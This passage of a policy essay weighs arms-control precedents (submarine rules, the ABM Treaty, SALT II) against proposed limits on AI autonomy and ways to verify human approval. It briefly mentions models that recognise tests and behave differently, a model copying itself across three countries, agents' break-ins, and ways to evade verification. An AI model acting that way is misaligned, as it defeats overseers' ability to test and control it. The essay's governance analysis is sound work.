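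Of the six agreements, the Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can restrict one activity without limiting capability. The powers accepted the ban largely because underground tests were good enough for designing weapons. It solved the problem of fallout, but people who had hoped it would lead to disarmament were disappointed. A limit on AI autonomy that worked equally well might prevent accidental attacks without slowing the AI race.

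### Missile defences and "an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building defences of their whole territory against long-range nuclear missiles. Each could keep two small sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. They also agreed not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They could modernise the defences they were allowed. The treaty placed only minor restrictions on research and development and had "little actual impact" on the US Army's programme, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Advanced Ballistic Missile Defense* (1977).

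To check compliance, each side used satellites and other "national technical means", which the other promised not to obstruct. They raised doubts about compliance in a joint Standing Consultative Commission.

Equipment built for other purposes was hard to regulate, because a radar that guides missiles against aircraft might also help to shoot down a nuclear warhead. The ABM Treaty therefore barred both sides from giving such equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode". That ability is difficult to see from a satellite, so in practice each side had to judge compliance largely by the other's tests, but the treaty did not define what counted as testing "in an ABM mode".

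In 1973, American intelligence picked up a signal during Soviet missile tests that resembled the radar of the SA-5, an air-defence system. By early 1975 the United States was reasonably confident that the SA-5 radar was tracking strategic missiles in flight, and it raised the matter in the commission. According to a Pentagon paper that Connor (1976) passed on in *SALT Compliance*, the Soviet side denied any test in an ABM mode and indicated that it was using the radar to take measurements at the test range, which the treaty allowed. The activity had stopped by then, and the United States declared the matter closed. The commission ended the activity without establishing its purpose, and according to the paper, the Soviet Union might have been taking measurements or trying to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence.

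The two sides took years to define the phrase, finally agreeing on a definition in 1978. The American commissioner set out some of the details (Buchheim, 1978, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*). Radars for early warning or for watching space were allowed to track strategic missiles as part of their normal work. If a missile merely passed through another radar's field of view, that did not count as tracking.

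New technology then reopened the question. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* (2018), the Pentagon decided in 1995 that a new naval defence system was legal despite its interceptor's speed, provided nobody tested it in an ABM mode. In 1997 Washington and Moscow tried to settle the question with numerical limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty would not limit interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second if neither country tested them against missiles faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The agreements never took effect.

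The Soviet Union did break the treaty once on a large scale. It began building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new radars of this kind only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The radar was too large to hide. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar.

For much of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's life, the defences it prohibited had little value. By 1990 each superpower had more than 11,000 strategic warheads, so 100 interceptors could have stopped less than 1% of them even if every one hit. The United States closed its only site in 1976. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, when it wanted to defend its whole territory, and withdrew in June 2002. The treaty had lasted 30 years, and the withdrawal followed its terms.

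### Making a bomber's role visible

The SALT II treaty (1979) capped each superpower's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, and later 2,250. Both sides used similar airframes for bombers and for other work, such as refuelling. An aircraft of a bomber type escaped the cap only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not serve as a heavy bomber. Removing the bomb bay would qualify, but repainting the aircraft would not. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers in this way within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and won an exemption by name for the Tupolev-142, which hunted submarines.

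The treaty classified missiles by type. If a state had flown one missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. If one cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres, all missiles of its type counted as long-range. Unarmed drones had to look different from cruise missiles, and neither side could convert them into long-range cruise missiles or the reverse.

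These rules show how negotiators can make a restriction on use checkable by limiting capability. A promise never to load bombs onto a tanker would have restricted only its use, but to satisfy a suspicious rival, the Soviet Union had to make the tanker unable to drop bombs. The Soviet Union gave up little because a tanker does not need to drop bombs.

SALT II never entered into force because the United States did not ratify it. Washington observed its limits anyway until May 1986, when Ronald Reagan ended the policy, mainly because of what he called a pattern of Soviet noncompliance (State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985.

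### What separates success from failure

Scharre and Lamberth group the conditions for successful arms control by whether states want an agreement and whether it is feasible. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or military stability. For an agreement to be feasible, the line between what is allowed and what is banned must be clear, armies must be able to obey it in practice, and each side must be able to see whether the other complies. Agreements are also more feasible when fewer states have to agree. They add that restraint usually rests on fear that the enemy will respond in kind, and that all of these conditions can change over time.

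| Agreement | Military value of what states gave up | Clarity of the line | Could a rival see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Very high in a long war | Clear until merchant ships joined the fighting | Yes | Collapsed in wartime |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Low, because underground tests remained | Very clear | Yes | Its three original members moved underground |
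| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low to Washington, high to Moscow | Depends on purpose | Hardly ever | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Low at first, higher later | Clear for sites, vague for tests | Usually | Lasted 30 years, with one large violation |
| SALT II aircraft rules, 1979 | Low | Clear | Yes, by design | Never in force |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Low | Narrow and fairly clear | After use | Has held |

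Military value predicts the results best, as Scharre and Lamberth would expect. States kept the restraints that required them to give up little of it. Being able to see violations helped a great deal in peacetime, when a state could complain and wait for an answer, but it did not preserve the submarine rules, even though each side could see the other breaking them.

Apart from nuclear agreements, only two major arms treaties since 1945 have had verification requirements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Without such requirements, states monitor each other by their own means. No higher authority can punish a state that cheats, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes, so states rely on reciprocity, which requires accurate information. False information led the Soviet Union to expand its germ weapons arsenal to match one that no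 longer existed.

The cases further weaken the claim that complete bans work better than rules with exceptions. The submarine rules fit the claim, since they had exceptions and were broken. But Scharre and Lamberth count the complete ban on biological weapons as largely successful, even though the largest germ-weapons programme in history ran while it was in force. The test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were both partial, and both lasted. Scharre and Lamberth do accept that complicated rules can work between two parties in peacetime. A simpler explanation for all of these cases may be that states kept a partial rule when obeying it put no one in immediate danger, and broke it when obeying it would have required a submarine captain to endanger the crew.

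They also hold that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. Two of the cases support this, since the United States followed SALT II for years without ratifying it, and states broke the submarine rules even though they were binding law. This is mildly encouraging for the unwritten understanding reached in Shenzhen. But six cases are too few to settle much, because the theory has about eight conditions and several tend to occur together.

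### Autonomous targeting

Requiring a person to approve each target closely resembles the submarine rules. A submarine had to surface to give its warning, and a drone has to keep a radio link open so that a person can approve the target. Both requirements leave the weapon more exposed when the enemy is most dangerous. Armed merchant ships made the submarine rules harder to obey in 1939, and jamming now makes an approval rule harder to obey. Judging by 1939, an approval rule for drones would probably fail early in a major war, even if every great power had signed it.

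Violations would be harder to detect with drones than they were with submarines. Everyone knew when a submarine had sunk a ship without warning, but no one can tell from a truck's wreckage whether a person or a program chose it as a target.

The prospects are better where delay is less dangerous. Two navies on patrol in peacetime are in a position more like that of the superpowers in 1972, because they can complain about suspicious behaviour and wait for a reply. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban could draw on the revulsion that helped the laser protocol, but armies would give up much more, because they have no substitute for these weapons as good as the dazzler was for blinding lasers.

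SALT II suggests that states could get around the problem of hidden software by counting weapons by type. If a state had ever tested one drone of a model operating without human approval, all drones of that model would count as autonomous. But the other side can observe missile tests with its instruments, whereas an army can test targeting software in a simulator. A drone may also need only a software update to become autonomous, while the Soviet Union would have needed weeks or months to turn an altered tanker back into a bomber.

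### Self-replicating models

Self-replication meets the first condition well, since most states would lose little by giving it up. Germ weapons are the closest parallel, because they too can spread back to the side that released them. But a state can hide work on either, and it is hard to prove that a state has kept a promise not to do it.

The test ban is a more useful precedent than a rule about purpose. It allowed underground explosions unless radioactive debris crossed the testing state's border. States could similarly allow trials of self-copying models on closed networks and treat any copy found outside as a breach. This rule would be clear, and no one would have to prove what a model was for.

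But radioactive fallout can be traced to a type of explosion and roughly to a place, and only a handful of states could build a nuclear bomb. A stray copy of a model that anyone can download may not be traceable to whoever released it. An AI system could also break an agreement without anyone ordering it to, a risk that bombs did not pose for the 1963 test ban.

### Unsupervised agents

None of the six agreements required states to give up anything as commercially valuable as unsupervised agents. Lasers, germs and missile defences all had links to civilian industry, but what the agreements banned was nearly always military. A general approval rule for agents would affect millions of users and give each state little in return. It does poorly on all of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. A ban on agents in nuclear command systems does much better on value and clarity, as the Lima affirmation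 on nuclear launch did, but neither state could see whether the other was complying.

These precedents give the least guidance on automated AI research. In 1972 the superpowers could leave missile-defence research almost unrestricted because a national defence would still have needed large radars, which took years to build and which the other side would have seen under construction. An AI company can benefit from letting agents do its research without building anything comparable first. Automated research is also itself a way of improving AI, so an agreement to restrict it could not leave research out, as the 1972 agreement largely did.

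## Whether a limit on autonomy can be verified

Premise 4 holds only if each side can check, without too great a burden, that people approve what the other's AI systems do. That approval depends on software settings and on how operators work. Unlike a large radar, neither is visible from a satellite.

A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead as one that attacks by itself. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator probably works alone, but that a weapon with one of them may still be able to. A data centre that runs AI agents also looks much the same from outside whether or not engineers approve the agents' actions. The chips may sit idle a little more often while agents wait for approval, but the company can use that time for other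 work.

Software can also be changed quickly. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning a supervised drone into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous option, and expect armies to reject any attempt as far too intrusive. A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for crew seats. But armies would then lose their remotely piloted drones too, and being able to keep them is much of what makes an autonomy limit attractive.

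### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors can see more than satellites can, but some of what they see would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without giving the monitoring state a large military advantage. Inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it, so greater openness can make a deal more dangerous to accept even as it makes cheating easier to detect. When the trade-off is severe, no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states arm even though both would prefer a deal.

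Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The powers did limit large warships, which their spies could monitor without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

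Coe and Vaynman also work out when a deal can hold without inspections. In simplified notation, the state that might cheat complies if

d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k.

As before, d is how much a state values a payoff one period from now. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having a deal, G is what a cheating state gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected profit.

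Suppose d = 0.95, S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.1. If a missile programme has a 5% chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as the rival has just over a 5% chance of noticing the attempt. If the forbidden step is a software update with a 90% chance of success, the left side cannot exceed 3.8 and the right side is 8.45. The deal then fails even if the rival notices every unfinished attempt, because so few attempts are left unfinished. These invented numbers overstate the problem somewhat, since a rival with similar drones could update its own software just as fast, reducing the cheat's gain.

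The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the differences with two variables, distinguishability and integration, which War on the Rocks illustrates with missiles and germs. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

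Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. For most weapons the distinction is between civilian and military uses, but for an autonomy limit it is between supervised and unsupervised uses. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they see more secrets when they do. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so a state can open a reactor to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft. The prospects for an agreement are worst when a technology's permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used.

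| Property | Can an observer tell permitted from forbidden? | What else would a close inspection reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous targeting | Rarely, unless the weapon has no radio link | The sensors, targeting methods and weaknesses of drones in use across an army |
| Self-replication | Yes, once someone finds a copy on a machine whose owner did not agree to it | Little, because the evidence is on the victim's machine |
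| Unsupervised agents | Rarely, because approvals leave few outside traces | Customers' data and the way a company works |
| Automated AI research | Large training runs are visible, but approvals are not | The models, code and plans that a company guards most closely |

Autonomous targeting and unsupervised agents therefore both have the worst combination. A limit on self-replication has better prospects because the victim of a breach has a strong reason to report it and can do so without access to its rival's laboratories. However, the copy may not show who released it.

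### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud's answer to the problem of hidden software is to stop looking for autonomous weapons and check instead that a person controlled each attack. Gubrud and Altmann describe how this could work:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon works only with physical keys that identify the operator and the commander.
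2. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the stretch of data just before and during the order. The army keeps this record.
3. A "glass box" on the console computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the box "glass" because everyone would know how its hardware and software work.
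4. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and collect the hashes.
6. If someone suspects that a weapon acted alone, the organisation asks the army for the record of that attack and checks it against the hash.

If the hash matches and the order came before the shot, the army had a record of an order at the time and has not changed it since. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security, because nobody can work out a record's contents from its hash. An army would have to reveal only the records of attacks that came under suspicion.

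The records could also show whether the operator had time to think. If one console issued 600 orders in an hour, the operator had an average of six seconds for each target, even if every order was genuine. No other method here gives such direct evidence of whether a human controlled the decisions or only formally approved them.

A matching hash does not prove that the original record was genuine. If an army fed the console a false video from the start, the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The scheme also covers only weapons that the army has registered and fitted with a box.

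Jamming causes another difficulty, because the two boxes exchange the hash by radio immediately after the attack and a drone that has lost its link cannot receive it. The drone's box would look much the same whether an operator had marked a truck before the link failed or the drone had chosen the truck itself. Investigators would have to rely on the army's own record from the console, so the scheme would be weakest under jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy.

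A state might also refuse to open a record. The treaty could count refusal as a breach. Nuclear non-proliferation rules can treat a state that will not cooperate this way, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that records of this kind need no speculative technology, only some changes to how armies handle data. An army could send its hashes in daily or weekly batches so that its rival could not use them to count its drones. Examining the records is politically harder, because human examiners would learn about the army's operations, staff and equipment. Delaying the examination by several years might make this tolerable and still deter some misuse, but it would not help a government that must decide within a week whether its rival has abandoned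 an agreement.

### Inspecting the weapons

Harack and colleagues also consider checks on the weapon itself. Inspectors could confirm that the AI has no connection to the firing mechanism, so that only an outside signal can fire the weapon. An army could get around this by having a second AI system send the signal from a distance. Even then, the weapon would need a working radio link, so the rule would still restrict its use.

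Inspectors could instead confirm that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. SALT II took this approach, making an aircraft's role visible by limiting what the aircraft could do. But a drone with a weak computer may also be unable to navigate without satellites or to follow a target that a person has marked, so the army would lose features that an autonomy limit could have allowed.

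A third possibility is to test an AI model, approve it, and then check that the approved model is the one in the weapon. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could show which model a weapon contains, perhaps even from its wreckage, but nobody is known to have built it. They also describe a weapon that could run only one model for its whole life. An army at war would find that hard to accept because it could not update the weapon's software when the enemy changed tactics.

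All these checks require the army to reveal part of the weapon's design. Harack and colleagues warn that an enemy could use nearly any such detail to plan countermeasures.

Suppose inspectors overcome these problems and can reliably read the software on any drone they choose, and suppose an army has secretly altered 5% of a large fleet. Each random inspection has a 95% chance of landing on an unaltered drone, so the chance of finding no altered drone in n inspections is 0.95ⁿ. After 59 inspections this is 4.8%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need about 59 inspections whether the army has 10,000 drones or 100,000. If the army has altered only 1% of the fleet, they need 299 for the same chance. If it has altered 5% but the inspectors recognise altered software only half the time, they need 119.

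Random inspection therefore takes surprisingly little effort, but it checks only the software loaded that day. The army could restore the approved version before the inspectors arrive and remove it after they leave, or keep the altered drones at a base it has not declared. A state that plans to stop requiring human approval on the first day of a war does not have to alter anything beforehand, so inspectors could examine every drone it owns and correctly report that the whole fleet complied.

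### Exercises, incidents and informants

States could invite each other to watch military exercises. Observers might ask the host to jam a drone's radio link and see whether the drone flies home or looks for a target. But the host could load software that complies with the limit just for that day, so if the drone flew home, it would show only that the host's drones can behave that way.

Staffing is harder to fake than software. If 600 drones reach their targets within ten minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each target, the unit needs 20 operators. Observers who counted only two would know that they could not be judging every target. An army could bring in extra operators for the visit, but it would have to train them, and repeated visits would make the pretence harder to keep up. Observers could also check whether the unit has the radios, consoles and shifts that supervision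 requires. This would be useful evidence of how the army expects to fight, but not of what it would do once it started losing operators.

Investigators can learn more after an attack, particularly if they recover the weapon. The absence of parts for operator control is strong evidence that a drone is autonomous, as Ukrainian technicians found when they examined the Russian V2U. If a drone does have a receiver, investigators need the software or the records to determine whether it acted autonomously. Washington and Beijing could request these through the AI incident channel described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but the channel alone would not oblige either government to hand them over.

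Incidents that involve AI agents leave more evidence, because the companies that run agents usually keep logs. Anthropic reconstructed its agents' break-ins this year from transcripts. But the company that caused an incident, or its government, normally holds the transcripts, and a rival would have to trust that they were complete. Sealing them with hashes as the agents worked would help, as it would for weapons.

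Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can sometimes discover what a state intends to do as well as what it has done. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal on a large scale. Simulators have probably weakened this argument since 2013, and an army can test its software in a war it is already fighting.

Baker and colleagues observe that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a breach, a secret shared by 20 people has about an 18% chance of coming out, and one shared by 500 has more than a 99% chance. A state therefore takes a large risk if it trains thousands of operators to stop approving attacks, but a much smaller one if it leaves its operators in place and has a small team prepare an alternative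 version of the software. Loyalty can make each insider's chance of reporting far lower than 1%, as it presumably was in the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

Researchers have made more progress on verifying rules for general-purpose AI, because training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips. Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to determine how states could check such rules. A state would first declare how it uses its large collections of chips. Its rival would then check that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses methods for confirming where chips are as a way to enforce export controls. These methods could also help find undeclared uses.

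Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification that work largely independently, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. They designed them for rules on models, data and code. The last column of the table lists what each layer could show about human approval.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Possible evidence of human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust | That the software requires a digital signature before an agent acts |
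| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Perhaps that a signature arrived |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure signs of activity such as power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Small uses can hide in the margin of error | None |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few or loyal | That staff have stopped reviewing requests |
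| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie without detection | How carefully staff review requests |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties have trouble confirming the findings | Orders to remove an approval step |

The verification layers that depend on people give the best evidence about approval. States could also use them soonest, since states could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems. But an autonomy limit would then depend on the loyalty of engineers and the quality of each side's spies, much as earlier agreements did.

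Harack and colleagues explain how the technical layers could protect secrets. The state under inspection runs its computations on hardware that produces hashes of the data and code. Later, it brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run a test both sides have agreed on, and release only the result. To check a model in daily use, the rival could pick a random sample of its answers after the hardware has produced the hashes, so the state could not prepare those answers for the inspection.

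This approach could reveal a great deal about what the chips did. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a system that could trace each run of a model to particular hardware at a particular time. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarizes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists three things to verify: how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they have tested its safety properly. Neither the tracing nor this list covers whether a person approved what the system went on to do.

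Some researchers choose rules partly because they can be measured. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would ideally restrict dangerous AI based on a safety case for each system. It uses a threshold on training compute because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss the better rule easily. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that even compute totals reveal too little to rule out secret development. Both works address limits on capability, which at least involve a physical quantity that can be measured.

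### Why approval is harder to detect than training

Harack and colleagues think the use of AI models is generally harder to regulate than their development, for four reasons. People use models in many places and for many purposes. Inspecting use exposes more private information than inspecting development. Even a small amount of use can be dangerous, so inspectors have to examine a large share of it. And most existing ways to prove which model produced an answer take far longer than producing the answer.

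They also point out that the same output can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the text may be identical whether the person who asked for it works for the hospital or intends to attack it. Whether a human approved an action is also a fact about the setting. An agent's request to delete a database, and the computation behind it, look the same whether an engineer reads the request or a program answers "yes" within a millisecond.

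States could make approval more visible by requiring a digital signature before an agent acts. Monitored chips might then prove that no action went ahead without one. They could not prove that a person used the signing key, because a company could give the key to a script. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann propose filming the operator's hands, which may be reasonable for a missile launch but not for an office where agents send hundreds of requests a day.

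Small-scale use is another gap in verification. Baker and colleagues aim to verify activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because checks on smaller uses would intrude on ordinary computing. But an agent can do serious damage with far less computing power. In Palisade's experiment, a model small enough to run on one rented computer copied itself across three countries. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and network taps might cover small uses of a leading model, but only if its weights never leave monitored hardware, which excludes every model that people can already download.

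Checks that depend on testing a model's behaviour are weaker still if the model can recognise the test and behave differently while it lasts.

A rule that a named person must approve every large training run would be much easier to verify. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for a long time, so the rival can see that a run needing approval took place. There would also be few enough runs for officials to approve each one in front of inspectors. But the rule would do little to control automated AI research.

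### How soon states could use these methods

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, they answered "no" immediately and "yes" after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they answered "very limited" immediately and "limited" after five years. A crash programme for a few important data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage one to three years. These estimates allow for some pessimistic possibilities, such as rapid improvements in algorithms and AI training spread across many small sites, but they assume that governments want to cooperate.

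Several pilot projects are now under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them:

- Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that uses network taps to record what one rack of Nvidia chips does, so that other computers can repeat the work and compare the results.
- Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

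Amodo gives three examples of what such systems could prove: that chips are running only finished models, that the model in use has passed certain tests, and that training follows an agreed plan. A state could prove all three while letting its agents act without any approval. The projects are also small, while an agreement would need to cover thousands of chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering questions, including whether manufacturers can make enough taps that can handle the traffic.

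Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. The method relies on "confidential computing", a feature of some recent chips that keeps data secret even while the chip processes it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. An agreement between those two countries would need a stronger method.

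There is some political interest in verifying limits on AI. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo, which sells engineering in this field and so has an interest in the work. In November, a group that includes Chinese and American researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could verify together. Most of this effort is going into checks on how states build and run AI models, so capability limits may become verifiable well before autonomy limits do.

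### Whether partial verification is enough

Gubrud argues that a treaty can work even if some breaches go undetected. If investigators can check any suspicious attack, a state that uses an autonomous weapon risks exposure for an uncertain military benefit. National intelligence agencies should be able to detect any programme large enough to threaten another country's security, and routine inspections would increase the risk of exposure. Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can also tolerate some delay in detecting a breach, provided they can still punish it.

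Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but the checks on drones are not. Three independent checks that each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach would together have about a 66% chance. But if an army waits until war begins to change its drones' software, peacetime inspections, observed exercises and old attack records all miss the change because they predate it.

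Partial verification seems most useful between armed states at peace, which have time to compare records after an incident. In a major war, investigators may not be able to reach the site, and a state already under attack has little further punishment to fear.

States sometimes accept agreements with little monitoring. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to make agreements they had previously avoided. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The Shenzhen understanding is informal, so by this reasoning a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could give the two governments a reason to put it in writing, even without inspectors.

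Others think rules of war need no verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect several such rules without any compliance measures, including the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, as well as many rules on how armies fight. Rules on autonomous weapons could work the same way, through military training, national law and fear of retaliation. States already seem to prefer this approach. Reviewers told Harack and colleagues that international discussions were moving towards measures that each state adopts publicly for itself.

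This argument shows that not every rule of war needs inspectors, but its examples are unusually favourable. Armies had little need for the banned bullets, fragments and lasers, and all three leave injuries that a doctor can recognise. An attack without human approval, however, may offer a large advantage and leave the same wreckage as one with approval. Gubrud and Altmann themselves conclude that autonomous weapons need strong compliance measures, because states could easily cross the line and might gain a military advantage by doing so.

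A rule does not need verification if each state would keep it whatever its rival did. That is probably true of human control over nuclear launch, but not of human approval in ordinary combat, where an army would have good reason to want proof that its rival was complying.

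## Whether an autonomy limit can last while capability grows

Premise 5 requires an autonomy limit to survive crises and further technical progress. The main objection is that this progress keeps the forbidden autonomy quick to adopt. If two rivals keep the limit for five years while improving their AI, each will end up with far better systems that still need a person's approval, and each could remove that requirement within days.

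### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to move from compliance to the forbidden activity. In nuclear diplomacy it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Before negotiations on the 2015 agreement, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. American negotiators were told to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The agreement achieved this by limiting Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its least capable type, 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and an enrichment level of 3.67%.

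Iran had already promised not to build a bomb when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That promise resembles an autonomy limit because it forbids the last step and leaves much of the underlying ability in place. The year of warning came from the caps on centrifuges and uranium, which were capability limits.

An army whose drones already find targets and wait for human approval has built most of an autonomous weapon. Suppose it needs two days to install software that skips the approval, and its rival needs 30 days to notice the change, confirm it and respond. The rival would then respond 28 days after the drones became autonomous. If the switch took a year instead, the rival could respond about 11 months before it was complete.

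The two days are only an illustration, and an army might need longer to test the software and retrain its units. But technical progress tends to shorten this time, because most improvements to permitted supervised weapons also improve the forbidden autonomous ones. An army without reliable target recognition would have to develop it first, which could take years. Once its supervised drones recognise targets well, it only has to remove the approval step.

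A short breakout time is less dangerous if the advantage builds up slowly. A company can remove an approval step from its research agents in seconds, but the research still takes time. METR found that progress at Anthropic ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the approval rule had cancelled all of that speed-up, a month of undetected cheating would gain the company about 27 extra days of progress at the old rate. A rival might recover from that, whereas a fleet of drones could do its damage in the first hour.

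### Relying on deterrence and habit

With so little warning, an autonomy limit for weapons has to depend mainly on deterrence and habit. Deterrence works if the rival can change its own drones just as fast, because cheating then brings only a brief advantage. Habit works more slowly, as an army trains operators, buys consoles and writes procedures around human approval. It would have to change all of these to fight without that approval, and its officers may come to see approval as part of doing their job well.

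Iran's record gives some support to the view that a state can stay close to a forbidden step for years without taking it. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. By June 2020 Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but the State Department judged that it was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association concludes that breakout time measures a country's capability, while its intentions depend on politics and perceived threats.

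But a short breakout time also alarms rivals. Iran's had fallen to about a week by early 2024, according to the Arms Control Association (2024). In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Breakout time was probably only one of several reasons for the attacks, but a government that believes its rival could let drones operate without human approval within two days has a similar motive to strike first, or to stop requiring approval for its own drones when a crisis begins.

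Deterrence and habit are therefore more reliable in a long peace than in the first days of a war. Navies had both in 1939, but the submarine rules still collapsed quickly. An autonomy limit that depends on them may prevent accidents for decades and then fail in a war, where people most wanted it to work.

### The case for limiting capability too

Some researchers conclude that states have to stop dangerous systems from being built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which they expect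 could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs while it trains a model:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
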